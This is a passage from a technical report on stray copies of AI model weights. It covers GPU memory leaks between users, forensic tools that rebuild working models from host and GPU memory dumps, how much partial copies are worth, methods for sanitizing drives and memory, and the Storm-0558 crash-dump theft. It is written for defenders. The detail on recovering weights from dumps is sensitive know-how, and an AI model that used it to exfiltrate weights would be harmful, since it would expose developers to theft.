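Administrators can also run the cleaner by hand, for example when a user logs out. It finishes before the GPU starts any new task, but a listener that runs between the end of the victim's job and the administrator's command can still read the data. Manual clearing is therefore better suited to handing a GPU from one user to the next than to protecting users who share it at the same time.

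Even automatic clearing of on-chip memory happens only between processes, as does the driver's clearing of GPU main memory. Neither clears memory between requests that one process handles for different customers. This matters little for weights, since those requests all use the same model.

Application developers could also overwrite on-chip memory themselves, but clearing takes time, and much of the code that handles weights is inside libraries that few developers inspect. Pustelnik and colleagues report that overwriting also works for registers on Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, but not on NVIDIA's. They recommend that GPU makers change the firmware to clear registers before a new program receives them.

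Browsers protect against this leak by default. WebGPU, which lets web pages use the GPU, initializes on-chip memory before a page's program can read it. Sorensen and Khlaaf's listener read only zeros through WebGPU, even on devices that leaked to ordinary programs.

### Later disclosures

AMD published a separate bulletin on registers, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, in August 2024, after *Whispering Pixels* appeared. It lists the flaw under its own number, CVE-2024-21969, and offers the same off-by-default mode as the remedy. By the February 2026 revision, AMD had moved the target for Vega cards on Windows from October to December 2025. The revision also lists drivers from 31 January 2026, two years after the first disclosure of on-chip leaks, for processors built into industrial and other specialised equipment.

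AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists CVE-2024-36353, the flaw in GPU main memory mentioned earlier, as fixed from version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD does not believe that the flaw affects products using ROCm, which makes it less worrying for large AI systems than it first appeared.

A newer flaw does concern data-centre hardware. AMD (2026) disclosed in May that firmware on the Instinct MI210, MI300X and MI325X, and on one Radeon PRO card, did not properly clean up "shared register resources". An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could access those resources from another. The flaw, CVE-2026-0427, has a severity of 4.6 out of 10. AMD found it internally and released fixes in June 2025, 11 months before disclosing it. In its description, AMD does not specify what the registers held. They may have contained settings rather than data from calculations,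 so the flaw is not evidence that weights leaked. It does show that partitioning a GPU between virtual machines depends on firmware that can fail to clean up.

Testing tools still have trouble with this kind of memory. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) benchmarks tools that find memory errors in GPU programs. It includes programs that read GPU main memory before writing to it, but leaves out the same error in on-chip shared memory because the researchers could not reliably establish the correct answer. Such tools look for mistakes within a program, so they would not replace a test for leaks between two users. An operator can test for those leaks by running Trail of Bits' published writer and listener on the exact GPU, driver and settings that will handle the weights, and repeating the test after each update.

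## Whether a memory image can be turned back into a working model

A memory image is a file that records what a machine's memory held at one moment. Even an image that holds every weight of a model is of little use to someone who can't tell which numbers belong to which layer. The best evidence on whether anyone can match weights to layers comes from digital forensics, where researchers build tools for investigators examining a model already in use.

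### Rebuilding a model from two memory images

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car has kept training its model since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer's copy no longer matches. An investigator who suspects a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model misbehave, needs the exact weights from the car. The researchers' tool, AiP, recovers them from memory.

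GPU memory holds the weights as long runs of numbers, with no markers between layers. Host memory holds the program's description of the model: its layers, the name and shape of each array of weights, and the GPU address where the array starts. AiP reads this description from an image of host memory and uses it to divide up the numbers in a GPU core dump. In one image-recognition model, for example, the description lists the first layer's weights as a 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 array, so the 864 numbers that start at the listed address belong to that layer. AiP then creates an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and fills in the weights.

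Host memory can also contain records of arrays that the program has already released. Some have the same shape as an array still in use, so AiP has to filter them out. It rejects a record if it points to an invalid address or if its reference count, the number of places in the program still using the array, is zero.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested AiP on a Linux machine with 16 GB of host memory and a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. They used five kinds of model, four for images and one for text, in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch. AiP recovered all 30 models, and each ran on a second computer with the same accuracy as before:

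| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 | 1.6, 1.10 and 1.11 |
| Weights per model | 2.8 million to 94.6 million | 0.9 million to 60.3 million |
| Accuracy before and after | 72.1% to 97.9%, unchanged | 64.1% to 98.5%, unchanged |
| Invalid records filtered out per model | 8 to 849 | None |
| Recovery time | 17 minutes to 5.9 hours | 74 seconds to 11 minutes |

Recovery time depended much more on the framework than on model size. One model with 16.5 million weights took 95 seconds in PyTorch 1.10 and more than four hours in TensorFlow 2.3. TensorFlow's records have fewer direct links between a model and its arrays, so AiP had to search for the connections.

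AiP also worked while a model was still training. The researchers took ten snapshots of each of two models, five minutes apart, and every recovered model matched the original's accuracy at the time of the snapshot. They took the host image before the GPU dump, so the weights could have changed in between. This probably did not interfere with recovery, because training changes the numbers in an array but normally not the array's location.

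AiP requires definitions of how the framework arranges its records, but no prior knowledge of the particular model. Each additional framework version required three to five new definitions. The tested versions are now several years old, so someone using AiP on a current system would have to update it first.

### What a GPU dump reveals by itself

Oygenblik and colleagues consider it impossible to tell where arrays start and end in GPU memory without the records in host memory. Jain and colleagues disagree, arguing that PyTorch and vLLM place weights in large, continuous regions in a predictable order, and that this is enough to infer the layers and their shapes.

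The disagreement may stem from different assumptions about what the person with the dump already knows. Someone who knows the architecture also knows the size of every array and can check whether the data fits that pattern. Otherwise, they have to infer the sizes from the data itself. Part of the evidence that Jain and colleagues cite comes from Hermes, an earlier attack that rebuilt models from traffic between the host and the GPU. That traffic can reveal the order of operations as well as the data, while a dump records only one moment.

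*GPUBreach* (2026), a study of attacks on GPUs, suggests that missing labels give limited protection. The researchers read the weights of language models from GPU memory, calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the average and the share of zeros, and compared them with statistics for known public models. Three versions of Llama 2 each scored 0.99 out of 1 against Llama 2, and no more than 0.29 against Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma. The comparison took about 15 minutes and identified the family a model came from. The researchers left producing a working copy to future work. A secret model built from scratch would have no public model from the same family to match.

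Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a puzzle in which someone had separated a small network into 97 unlabelled layers. The network had 48 blocks, each with an input layer and an output layer, plus one final layer. There were about 10<sup>122</sup> possible arrangements, too many to try. Park found the right one in two steps:

1. To pair the layers, Park multiplied every output matrix by every input matrix. Training had left a distinctive pattern along the diagonal of the product when the two belonged together. Correct pairs scored at least 1.76 on a measure of this pattern, and wrong pairs at most 0.58.
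2. To order the blocks, Park sorted them by how much each one changed its input, then swapped neighbours whenever this brought the network's predictions closer to the original's. After 122 swaps, the predictions matched exactly.

This is a much easier problem than rebuilding a model from a real dump. The network had only about 450,000 weights, the layers were already separate, and Park had both the code for them and 10,000 examples of the original's predictions to check against. The result shows that trained weights contain clues to their order, but not that anyone could find the boundaries between layers in a raw dump.

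A crash that produces a full GPU dump often also produces an ordinary core dump of the host program. Together, the two files might contain everything AiP needs, since the model's description is in the program's own memory. Nobody appears to have tested this, and AiP used an image of the whole machine. Still, an operator would be wise to treat the two files as a complete copy of that GPU's weights and store them separately.

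Weights found in uncleared GPU memory are harder to turn back into a working model. The next tenant normally can't see the previous tenant's host memory and may receive the old data in a different order. A whole-machine crash image filtered at level 31 would not help either, because it leaves out the memory of ordinary programs, which contains the model's description.

Jain and colleagues propose a defence based on the same reasoning. Their software, CloakLM, shuffles the layers and scatters the weights across GPU memory so that a raw capture no longer has a regular layout. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible. They exclude attackers who can read the serving machine's record of where everything is, but an image of host memory could give an attacker that record.

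### When the model has its own code

Weights and a list of layers are not always enough to run a model. If a developer has written a new kind of layer, the standard frameworks don't contain the code for it. *Achieving Zen*, a paper by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues for a February 2026 security conference, addresses this problem with a tool called Zen.

Zen recovers the code from memory as well. Python translates a program into an intermediate form called bytecode, which stays in host memory while the program runs. Zen picks out the bytecode for the model's layers and compares the model with a library of open models to find the closest match. It then applies the differences to a working installation of that match. In the paper's example, a drone's memory contained 59,054 functions, of which 342 belonged to the model. Zen identified the model as a version of YoloV5, an open image-recognition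 model. This version added nine classes (groups of related code) and eight functions, and changed three existing functions.

The researchers tested Zen on seven open models and 14 customized versions of them, which differed from the originals in 3.2% to 83.3% of their functions. Zen identified the right related model every time, and all 21 models ran again. Exporting the recovered weights and structure to ONNX, a common file format, instead worked for only one of the 14 customized versions.

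The largest model was Llama 3, with 8.0 billion weights, about 85 times as many as AiP's largest. The researchers measured most of the smaller models' performance on test data and found no change or almost none, but they tested the Llama models only by reading the output for 100 text samples and judging whether it was reasonable. That would not reveal small errors in the weights. The paper also describes capturing host memory for these tests, but not GPU memory, so the result is weak evidence about recovering 8 billion weights from a GPU.

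Every customized model in the test also had its relative in Zen's library. Oygenblik and colleagues defend this choice by citing a survey in which at least 89% of participants relied heavily on open-source code. Such reliance may be typical of companies that adapt existing models, but a leading developer's own architecture might have no close public relative. An investigator would then have to recreate the software environment by hand.

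### Language-model apps on phones

In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues study apps that run a language model entirely on a phone. Their tool, ORISA, recovers deleted conversations from the app's memory. The complete model file is already in the phone's storage, so ORISA takes the weights from there rather than from memory.

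The researchers tested ten Android apps on a Google Pixel 6, each with three small models and two limits on how much of the conversation the model could use at once, for a total of 60 combinations. For each combination, they held a conversation longer than the limit, deleted it in the app and captured the app's memory. ORISA then searched the captured memory for the conversation's tokens and the KV cache, the intermediate results a model keeps to avoid reprocessing earlier text. It recovered all the tokens and KV cache within the limit, along with an average of 38% of the tokens and 33% of the KV cache from older text that the model could no longer use.

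ORISA then loaded the recovered data into new sessions with a higher limit. These sessions could repeat an average of 46 facts from the conversation, although only 27 had been within the original limit. In a separate test with 450 questions, the rebuilt sessions gave the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers as the originals.

The apps discarded the address of some of this data when the user deleted the conversation, so ORISA searched memory for the right kind of header and checked the contents against the model's known dimensions. A similar search might work for weights if they had a recognizable header, but the raw arrays that AiP found on the GPU had none.

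The apps' memory also contained a description of the model, including its number of layers and the low-precision format of its weights. ORISA used this description to choose the right file when a phone held several models. These details would also help someone interpret weights in a format that AiP has never handled.

### Would this work on a frontier model?

The published tests stop at 8 billion weights, so any conclusion about the largest models is an extrapolation. A model with a trillion weights is more than 10,000 times the size of the largest model tested in AiP and 125 times the size of the largest tested in Zen.

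Size alone is probably not the main obstacle. AiP spent most of its time searching records in host memory, and the number of records depends on how many arrays a model has, not on how many weights each holds. AiP followed 940 GPU addresses for its largest model. A trillion-parameter model could have a few thousand arrays, or many more if the software stores each part of a layer separately, but not 10,000 times as many. Copying the data would take longer, but still only minutes.

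Low-precision formats could make recovery harder. Software often stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits, with separate scale factors for converting the stored numbers back into approximate weights. Someone who found the right boundaries but misread the format would get nonsense. The serving program constantly decodes the weights, so it must contain the information needed to do so. However, that information could be built into compiled GPU code, where it would be harder to find than the labelled description in the phone apps.

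Custom software is a further obstacle. AiP and Zen both depend on common frameworks, and Zen's prototype works only with Python programs. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, someone would first have to work out how a new framework arranges its records in memory, and C++ programs would need dedicated engineering. A large developer's serving system may well have custom compiled parts, which would slow down an outsider much more than an employee or an intruder who had also stolen the source code.

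Hardware encryption can block the method. Some processors encrypt host memory, so an image taken from outside the protected program contains only scrambled data. The forensic tools are designed for unencrypted images.

Recovery would be much easier than in these tests if whole weight files remained in spare host memory after loading. Common model file formats list the name and shape of every array, so someone with an image containing a complete file could interpret the weights without a GPU dump or a tool like AiP. The same is true of checkpoints on a RAM disk.

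### How many machines would it take?

AiP's tests used one GPU. When a model is split over many, each program's memory probably describes only its own shard in detail. An investigator would then need GPU dumps and host images from enough machines to cover the whole model. For the trillion-parameter example, with eight GPUs in each machine, the numbers would be:

| Set-up | Machines | Images needed |
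|---|---|---|
| Serving, on one server | 1 | 1 host image and 8 GPU dumps |
| Training, with a full copy in each group of 64 GPUs | 8 | 8 host images and 64 GPU dumps |
| Training, fully sharded over 1,024 GPUs | 128 | 128 host images and 1,024 GPU dumps |
| The same fully sharded job, with checkpoints on RAM disks that each pair of machines shares | 64 | 64 host images |

Serving is a greater concern than training mainly because one badly protected server could expose the entire model, while a fully sharded training job would require access to the whole cluster (compare the first and third rows). Checkpoint copies can undo some of that protection because they halve the number of machines needed and remove the need for GPU dumps (last row).

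Timing matters too, because shards captured at different steps of a training run belong to different versions of the model. Late in a run, the weights usually change little between steps, so shards from neighbouring steps might still work together, but AiP's tests don't cover this.

Shards of a served model stay compatible across crashes, but each GPU dump would still need host records from the same run, because the addresses can change whenever the program restarts. Eight GPU dumps from eight crashes might therefore need eight matching core dumps. The alternative would be to infer the layout from the data, which Jain and colleagues think is possible.

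### What is part of a model worth?

Oygenblik and colleagues state that AiP needs a complete memory image, and neither their tests nor Zen's included models with missing weights. How useful a partial copy is therefore has to be inferred from how models work, and it depends on which part is missing.

Suppose someone has dumps from seven of the eight GPUs that serve the trillion-parameter model, or 87.5% of the weights. The missing eighth could take several forms:

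- If each GPU holds a run of consecutive layers, the copy lacks about 12 of the 100 blocks but has all the others intact.
- If each GPU holds a slice of every layer, every layer has a gap.
- If the model is a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of many parallel sub-networks, the copy may lack an eighth of these experts.

Missing layers may be the easiest gap to repair. In many networks, including most language models, each block makes a fairly small change to the data passing through it. Park cites earlier research that found such blocks can be swapped with limited effect on the output. In Park's own puzzle, the first rough ordering gave predictions close to the original's, with a mean squared error of 0.037 on normalized data. Developers also make smaller models by removing layers they choose from a trained one and briefly training what remains, but a thief with a partial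 copy can't choose which layers are missing.

A copy missing some experts might also run, since the software could send tokens to the remaining ones. Gaps in every layer would probably do the most damage. In all three cases, further training could recover some of the lost ability and might cost much less than training from scratch. But the thief would need suitable data, computing power and skill, and the forensic studies don't show how much of the original's ability would return.

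At the other extreme, one server from the fully sharded training job holds less than 1% of the weights, which is too little to run the model. There is also no reason to expect it to save much on training a replacement. The training state includes a master copy of the weights, but only for the same shard. The server's GPUs may hold more of the model if they still contain layers gathered from other servers.

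Small fragments can be more valuable when a secret model is based on a public one. If a company has fine-tuned an open model, a thief can fill the gaps in a partial copy with the original's weights, and the result might keep some of what the company added. Some companies leave the open model unchanged and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts its behavior. An adapter is often less than 1% of the model's size, so a small leak could contain everything the company wanted to keep secret.

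A fragment of a model can also help an attacker read a conversation through LeftoverLocals, which requires the model's output weights. If the model is secret, the attacker can't download those weights, but a dump from the GPU that holds them could supply them. At 16 bits per weight, the output matrix in the LeftoverLocals demonstration would take up about 262 MB, or 2% of the model.

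## How memory and drives are sanitized

A stray copy of a model stops being a risk once the drive or memory chip holding it is sanitized, meaning that its data is infeasible to recover. How thorough the sanitization must be depends on who might try to recover the data. A wipe that defeats ordinary recovery software may still leave data that a laboratory could recover by reading the chips directly.

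### NIST's three methods

The main reference in the United States is SP 800-88, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes it for federal agencies, and companies can follow it voluntarily. Revision 2, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. In the draft from July of that year, Chandramouli and Hibbard define three methods:

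| Method | What it involves | What it should withstand | Is the drive reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting every location the user can address, or a factory reset if the device doesn't allow overwriting | Simple recovery attempts through the drive's normal interface | Yes |
| Purge | Usually a special device command that overwrites the data, erases the memory blocks or destroys the encryption key | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Usually |
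| Destroy | Melting, burning or otherwise breaking down the drive | State-of-the-art laboratory techniques | No |

Clearing is a poor choice for the weights of a leading model, because a thief could afford to recover the data in a laboratory. Data can also survive attempts to destroy a drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that shooting a hole through a drive can leave readable portions, and they advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data. SNIA, a storage industry association, explains that a 2 mm square of a hard disk's platter can hold a lot of recoverable data.

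The 2014 version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* included instructions for particular kinds of device. According to its announcement, the new version drops these, except for cryptographic erase, and concentrates on how to run a sanitization programme. It refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard their organisation has approved.

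The draft also discourages the old practice of overwriting hard drives many times, in some cases 39, because the extra passes add very little protection. A more debatable change is that staff no longer need to check the result by reading back a sample of the drive's contents, unless their organisation requires it. They should confirm that the tool or drive reported success and look into any errors. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, describes the same rule in its summary of the final version.

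The guidelines are little help with GPU memory. Chandramouli and Hibbard count RAM as a storage medium but advise most organisations to focus on media that keep their contents without power. That advice makes sense for a discarded computer but is less useful to a cloud operator whose GPUs stay powered from one customer to the next.

### What IEEE 2883 adds

IEEE 2883, published in 2022, supplies the technical detail. According to SNIA (2023), it was written in response to a lack of mandatory requirements in some earlier standards. If a standard contains only recommendations, a manufacturer can claim to comply with it whatever its drives do.

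SNIA (2022) explains that the standard uses nearly the same three methods, with "destruct" in place of "destroy", and specifies techniques for each type of storage and interface. The same wipe tool can achieve different results depending on the type of storage. Dell reports that its built-in tool achieves a purge on NVMe solid-state drives, the usual kind in AI servers, but only a clear on eMMC, a cheaper kind of flash storage found in small devices.

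Dell adds that its software only sends the command. The drive's manufacturer decides what the drive does in response, so the operator relies on firmware it can't inspect. Data-centre drives have a common standard for purging, though. According to SNIA, both the general NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data-centre drives refer to IEEE 2883. SNIA (2024) reported that the IEEE working group was still exploring whether to set up a certification programme.

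### Why overwriting misses data on a solid-state drive

A solid-state drive writes new data to fresh cells instead of overwriting the old data, because it can erase flash memory only in large blocks. The old version stays in the flash until the drive erases the whole block.

Drives also contain more flash than their stated capacity. The spare space replaces worn-out cells and gives the drive room to rearrange data. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can address 900 GB. Over time, user data can end up anywhere in the 1,024 GB, but an overwriting program can only write to the addressable 900 GB and can't control which cells receive the new data.

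In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues described an erasure test in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*. They filled drives with a recognizable 88-byte pattern, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the flash chips directly to check for remaining data. The reading equipment cost about $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

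| Erasure attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The drive's own erase command, on the seven drives where they could check it | Four drives erased reliably; two worked only under certain conditions; one reported success and kept all the data |
| Overwriting the whole drive, on eight drives without encryption | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive still held about 1 GB, or 1%, after 20 passes |
| Overwriting a single file, with 13 published procedures | Every procedure failed; the worst result on a solid-state drive left about 76% of the file |
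| Deleting files and overwriting the free space 100 times | 79% to 87% of the data remained on the solid-state drive |
| Exposing flash chips to a strong magnetic field | All the data remained on all seven chips |

The single-file results matter most for incidental copies, because an engineer who finds a core dump or an old checkpoint on a busy server will want to erase that file and leave the rest of the drive alone. Erasing single files worked worst of the methods tested. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues wrote 1,000 small files to a drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them in its flash memory.

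The hidden space can be large enough to fit a big model. The tested drives had 6% to 25% more flash than advertised, which would be about 0.5 to 2 TB on an 8 TB drive. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per weight. The leftover data would be a mix of whatever the drive had stored recently, so a complete model is unlikely, but large pieces of one are plausible.

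These were small drives from 15 years ago, and the failure rates do not apply to current drives. But flash still works the same way, so overwriting has the same weakness today.

### Newer tests

Wei and colleagues (2011) proposed erasing single files by "scrubbing", in which the drive changes all the remaining 1s in a page of flash to 0s. *Data Recovery from “Scrubbed” NAND Flash Storage* (Hasan and Ray, 2020) showed that scrubbed data could be recoverable, because a cell's charge can still carry a trace of its old value. This recovery takes far more skill than reading a file that the drive failed to erase.

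Studies of drives already in circulation suggest that poor erasure is still common. In *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence* (2025), Schneider, Fukami and colleagues examined 1,211 cheap USB drives that shops had sold as new and recovered meaningful data from 76 (6%), apparently because the makers had reused old flash chips. They found no sign of reused chips in 435 higher-priced USB drives. *Page-Overwrite Data Sanitization in 3D NAND Flash* (2025) cites a finding that 42% of used solid-state drives sold on eBay contained recoverable data, but this figure comes from Blancco, which sells erasure products. Neither figure describes data-centre drives, whose owners usually have formal disposal procedures.

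The most relevant recent test was of self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything they store. Brož, Čierniková and colleagues (2026), in *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives*, tested 38 drive models for laptops and desktops, some of them second-hand. They wrote a repeating pattern to each drive, had the drive replace its encryption key and read the same area again. The data they read back should have looked random, because the drive was now decrypting it with the wrong key.

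On five drives, the scrambled data repeated in places where the original had repeated, which means that the drives had applied their encryption incorrectly. Someone could tell from this that two parts of the drive had once held identical data, but could not read the data. Brož and colleagues consider the flaw very hard to exploit. The flaw would reveal even less about model weights, because long runs of weights rarely repeat exactly.

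The researchers could not apply this test to recent drives, which return only zeros after a key change. Those zeros don't prove that the old data or the old key is gone, because a drive can return zeros for any address it has marked as empty, whatever is still in the flash. This is one argument for dropping the requirement to read back a sample. But reading back a sample would have exposed the drive that reported success to Wei and colleagues and erased nothing, whereas that drive would have passed a status check. SNIA's 2024 presentation describes a newer NVMe feature that should help by letting the owner inspect the storage itself after a sanitize command.

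### How cryptographic erase works

Cryptographic erase avoids the problem of finding every old copy by making all of them unreadable at once. On a self-encrypting drive, it works like this:

1. The drive generates a random key and keeps it inside the drive.
2. It encrypts all data with this key before writing it to the flash, including data that later ends up in spare blocks.
3. It usually protects the key by encrypting it with a second key, called a wrapping key.
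4. When the owner sends the erase command, the drive destroys the first key or the wrapping key.
5. The drive creates a new key for future data. The old data is still in the flash, but nobody can decrypt it.

Among other conditions, cryptographic erase requires the drive to have encrypted the data from the first write. If an operator turns on encryption after a job has saved weights, unencrypted remains may still be in the flash, and destroying the key leaves them readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on cryptographic erase when this has happened or when nobody knows whether it has.

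Destroying a drive's encryption key erases the data only if no other copy of the key exists. Organisations often keep backup keys so that they can recover data if someone forgets a password, and each backup can undo the erasure. Keys can also leak into the same places as weights. Brož and colleagues note that Linux keeps the password for a self-encrypting drive in memory so that a computer can wake from sleep, and that an attacker could recover it from a memory snapshot.

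Software encryption, in which the operating system encrypts the data, has the same weakness, because the key has to be in the kernel's memory while the drive is in use. A kdump image filtered at level 31 might therefore contain no weights but still contain the key to a drive that stores them. An operator who destroys the drive's key should also look for old crash images.

The key must be hard to guess. Under the draft guidelines, the protection is only as strong as the weaker of the key and the encryption method, and BitRaser reports that the final version calls for a strength of at least 128 bits. At a trillion guesses per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years. But if a faulty random number generator could produce only 2<sup>40</sup> different keys, trying them all would take about a second.

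Brož and colleagues also tested the random numbers that drives supply to the computer, and seven of the 38 models failed. Two of them produced a predictable sequence of values from 0 to 32. The researchers could not tell whether the drives used the same generator for their encryption keys. If the drives did, cryptographic erase on those models would offer little protection.

Finally, the drive has to destroy the key, which is hard for an outsider to verify. One drive that Wei and colleagues tested erased itself this way in under a second, but they could not confirm that the key was gone even by taking the drive apart. Chandramouli and Hibbard ask manufacturers to publish how their drives handle each step. In their sample statement, a drive that finds a defect where it stores a key tries to rewrite that location, and can then report success if the rest of the operation worked. A buyer would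 want to know whether the old key could survive in the defective location.

Despite these weaknesses, cryptographic erase is probably the best method for most incidental copies on drives. It reaches spare blocks, and an operator can combine it with a block erase so that the data is not exposed if one of them fails. It may be the only practical method for cloud storage, where the customer cannot access the physical drives.

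Cryptographic erase can also be limited to part of a drive, because some drives can encrypt separate regions with separate keys. An operator could keep core dumps, swap and staged files in one region and destroy its key after each job, leaving the rest of the drive intact. This only works if the software keeps its files in that region, and a dump that a program writes to its own working folder could easily end up elsewhere.

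### Clearing host memory

Linux has two optional settings for clearing host memory more thoroughly. The first, init_on_alloc, fills memory with zeros whenever the kernel allocates it, including for its own use. According to *Enable heap memory zeroing on allocation by default*, a page of Linux's configuration help, this slows most workloads by less than 1% and some artificial tests by up to 7%.

The second, init_on_free, fills memory with zeros as soon as a program releases it. It is more useful for incidental copies because it removes leftover weights even if no other program ever needs the space. The help text in the Linux Kernel Driver DataBase's *CONFIG_INIT_ON_FREE_DEFAULT_ON* describes it as a defence against memory forensics and cold boot attacks. The free pages in a whole-machine crash dump would then contain only zeros. Most workloads slow down by 3% to 5% because the processor has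 to fetch memory it has not used recently. In July 2025, *configs/hardening* (Cook, 2025) proposed turning the setting on in Linux's optional security profile.

Neither setting affects memory that is still in use, such as the file cache, pinned buffers or checkpoints on a RAM disk. An operator has to drop the cache, end the process or delete the checkpoint before init_on_free can clear the space.

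### Resetting a GPU

A GPU reset is mainly meant to get a faulty GPU working again, and it may leave old data in memory. NVIDIA's manual, in an extract posted by Tasoulas, describes the reset as a way to clear certain memory errors or recover a GPU that has stopped responding. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*, a guide for machines whose GPUs are directly linked, warns that programs must set up all their GPU memory again afterwards. The programs can no longer use their old data, but the GPU may not have overwritten it. In 2014 tests, Maurice and colleagues found leftover data after a reset when error correction was off.

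In NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, the host resets the GPU when a protected virtual machine shuts down, and the GPU's own firmware clears its memory before anyone else can use it. This is more secure than ordinary passthrough, where the clearing may depend on a driver that the previous customer controlled, but it still relies on NVIDIA's firmware working as described.

Manufacturers sometimes publish a statement of volatility, which lists every memory chip in a product and whether each one keeps data without power. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend these statements for planning but warn that vendors describe the details differently. For a GPU server, the statement would help staff find small chips that keep their data, such as those holding firmware. It would help less with GPU main memory, which loses its data when powered off, because the provider may never power it off between customers.

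### What cloud providers do between customers

Customers usually have to rely on a provider's own account of how it wipes machines. AWS, for example, says that the software running its virtual machines clears a customer's host memory before making it available to anyone else. It also says that the hardware encrypts the local NVMe drives and destroys the keys when the customer stops or ends the virtual machine. If both measures work as described, they make most copies in host memory and on local drives unrecoverable, including swap and core dumps that the customer forgot about. GPU main memory has to be cleared in a separate step.

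Bare-metal servers are harder to wipe. The customer rents the whole physical machine, so there may be no provider software running underneath to clear memory when the rental ends. The customer also has administrator rights and could have changed the drives' security settings. Just restarting the operating system could leave data in GPU memory, so a careful provider would cut the power long enough for the memory to lose its contents, then start its own system and send sanitize commands to every drive.

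Some smaller GPU rental services offer machines that belong to other companies or to individuals, so the firm that signs the contract may not be the one that wipes the drives. The machine's owner could also copy the weights while the job is running, which no wiping procedure would prevent.

A customer can get some evidence of whether a provider wipes its machines by renting one and looking for leftover data before using it. Finding another customer's data would prove that wiping had failed. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the customer can't see a drive's spare blocks and can't know who used the machine before. Professional auditors can inspect a provider's procedures and records, but this is less direct than taking drives apart to look for leftover data, as Wei and colleagues did.

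Apple built erasure into Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests that are too demanding for a customer's own device. Each server discards the encryption keys for its data storage when it restarts, which makes leftover files unreadable even if nobody deletes them. Apple also limits what crash logs can contain. These measures protect users' data rather than Apple's model weights, but a company could also use them for dumps and temporary files that contain weights.

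### What erasure costs

The cost of erasure depends mostly on how fast a device can write. For current hardware, the minimum times are roughly:

| Task | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear 288 GB of GPU main memory | 8 TB per second | 36 milliseconds |
| Clear 2 TB of host memory | 200 GB per second | 10 seconds |
| Overwrite an 8 TB NVMe drive once | 12 GB per second | 11 minutes |
| Overwrite an 8 TB SATA drive once | 500 MB per second | 4.4 hours |
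| Destroy a drive's encryption key | Does not depend on size | Under a second |

Brož and colleagues give the two drive speeds as practical limits for fast NVMe and older SATA connections. Sustained writing is often slower, and overwriting wears out the flash. The GPU figure assumes that clearing runs at the memory's full speed, which real drivers may not achieve. In the forum report on an NVIDIA A10, releasing 16 GB caused a delay of 300 to 400 milliseconds, while overwriting that much at the card's full memory speed of 600 GB per second should take about 27 milliseconds.

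Even the slower methods cost little compared with the value of the weights. At $88 an hour, the machine price in Google's checkpointing example, an 11-minute wait costs about $16. A server can overwrite all its drives at once. Clearing the GPUs at full speed costs a fraction of a cent.

Continuous protection can cost more than a wipe at the end of a job. Google's example job used 1,000 machines for a week and cost about $14.8 million. If init_on_free slowed the whole job by 3%, it would add roughly $440,000. The actual cost should be much lower, because GPUs do most of the computation in training and the setting only affects host memory. But an engineer who sees "3% to 5%" in the help text has an obvious reason to leave the setting off. AMD's isolation mode is also off by default.

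### Why copies survive anyway

If erasure is this easy, most surviving copies are ones that nobody told the system to erase. Cleanup often runs as the last step of a job, and a job that crashes never reaches it. It is more reliable to have a separate service on each machine do the wiping, and to have the cluster block new jobs on that machine until the service has finished.

Staff also often fall back on ordinary deletion because the drive holds other data, such as the operating system or another team's files, and most sanitize commands apply to the whole drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer sanitizing the whole device where possible, but accept partial sanitization if the alternative is doing nothing.

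SNIA notes that physical destruction may be the only way to sanitize a drive that no longer responds, but the owner can't destroy a drive and also return it under warranty. Under NIST's draft, a drive that goes back to the manufacturer for good has left the organisation's control. Encrypting the drive from the start, with the key stored elsewhere, avoids the choice between destroying the drive and returning it.

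NIST's draft recommends a certificate for each sanitized device, with its serial number, the method and the name of the person who checked the result. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that these certificates can't show whether staff wiped every device that needed it. The draft also assumes that an organisation already knows where its sensitive data is, but organisations often don't know where incidental copies of weights are.

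## How hard stray copies are to find and count

An organisation can erase only the copies it can find. Microsoft once tried to trace a stolen signing key to a crash dump, and US investigators later examined how much progress Microsoft had made. The case did not involve model weights, but few searches of this kind are as well documented.

### The Storm-0558 investigation

A signing key lets its holder create tokens that prove a user's identity to an online service. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which several sources link to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), published that September, gave this account of the theft:

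1. In April 2021, a system that signed tokens for consumer accounts crashed and left a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the dump, but a race condition (an error that depends on the exact timing of events) let it stay.
3. A check for key material in the dump missed it.
4. Staff believed the dump was harmless and moved it from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network.
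5. A scan for credentials there missed the key again.
6. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who could read the debugging environment.

Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough, but it called this the most probable route.

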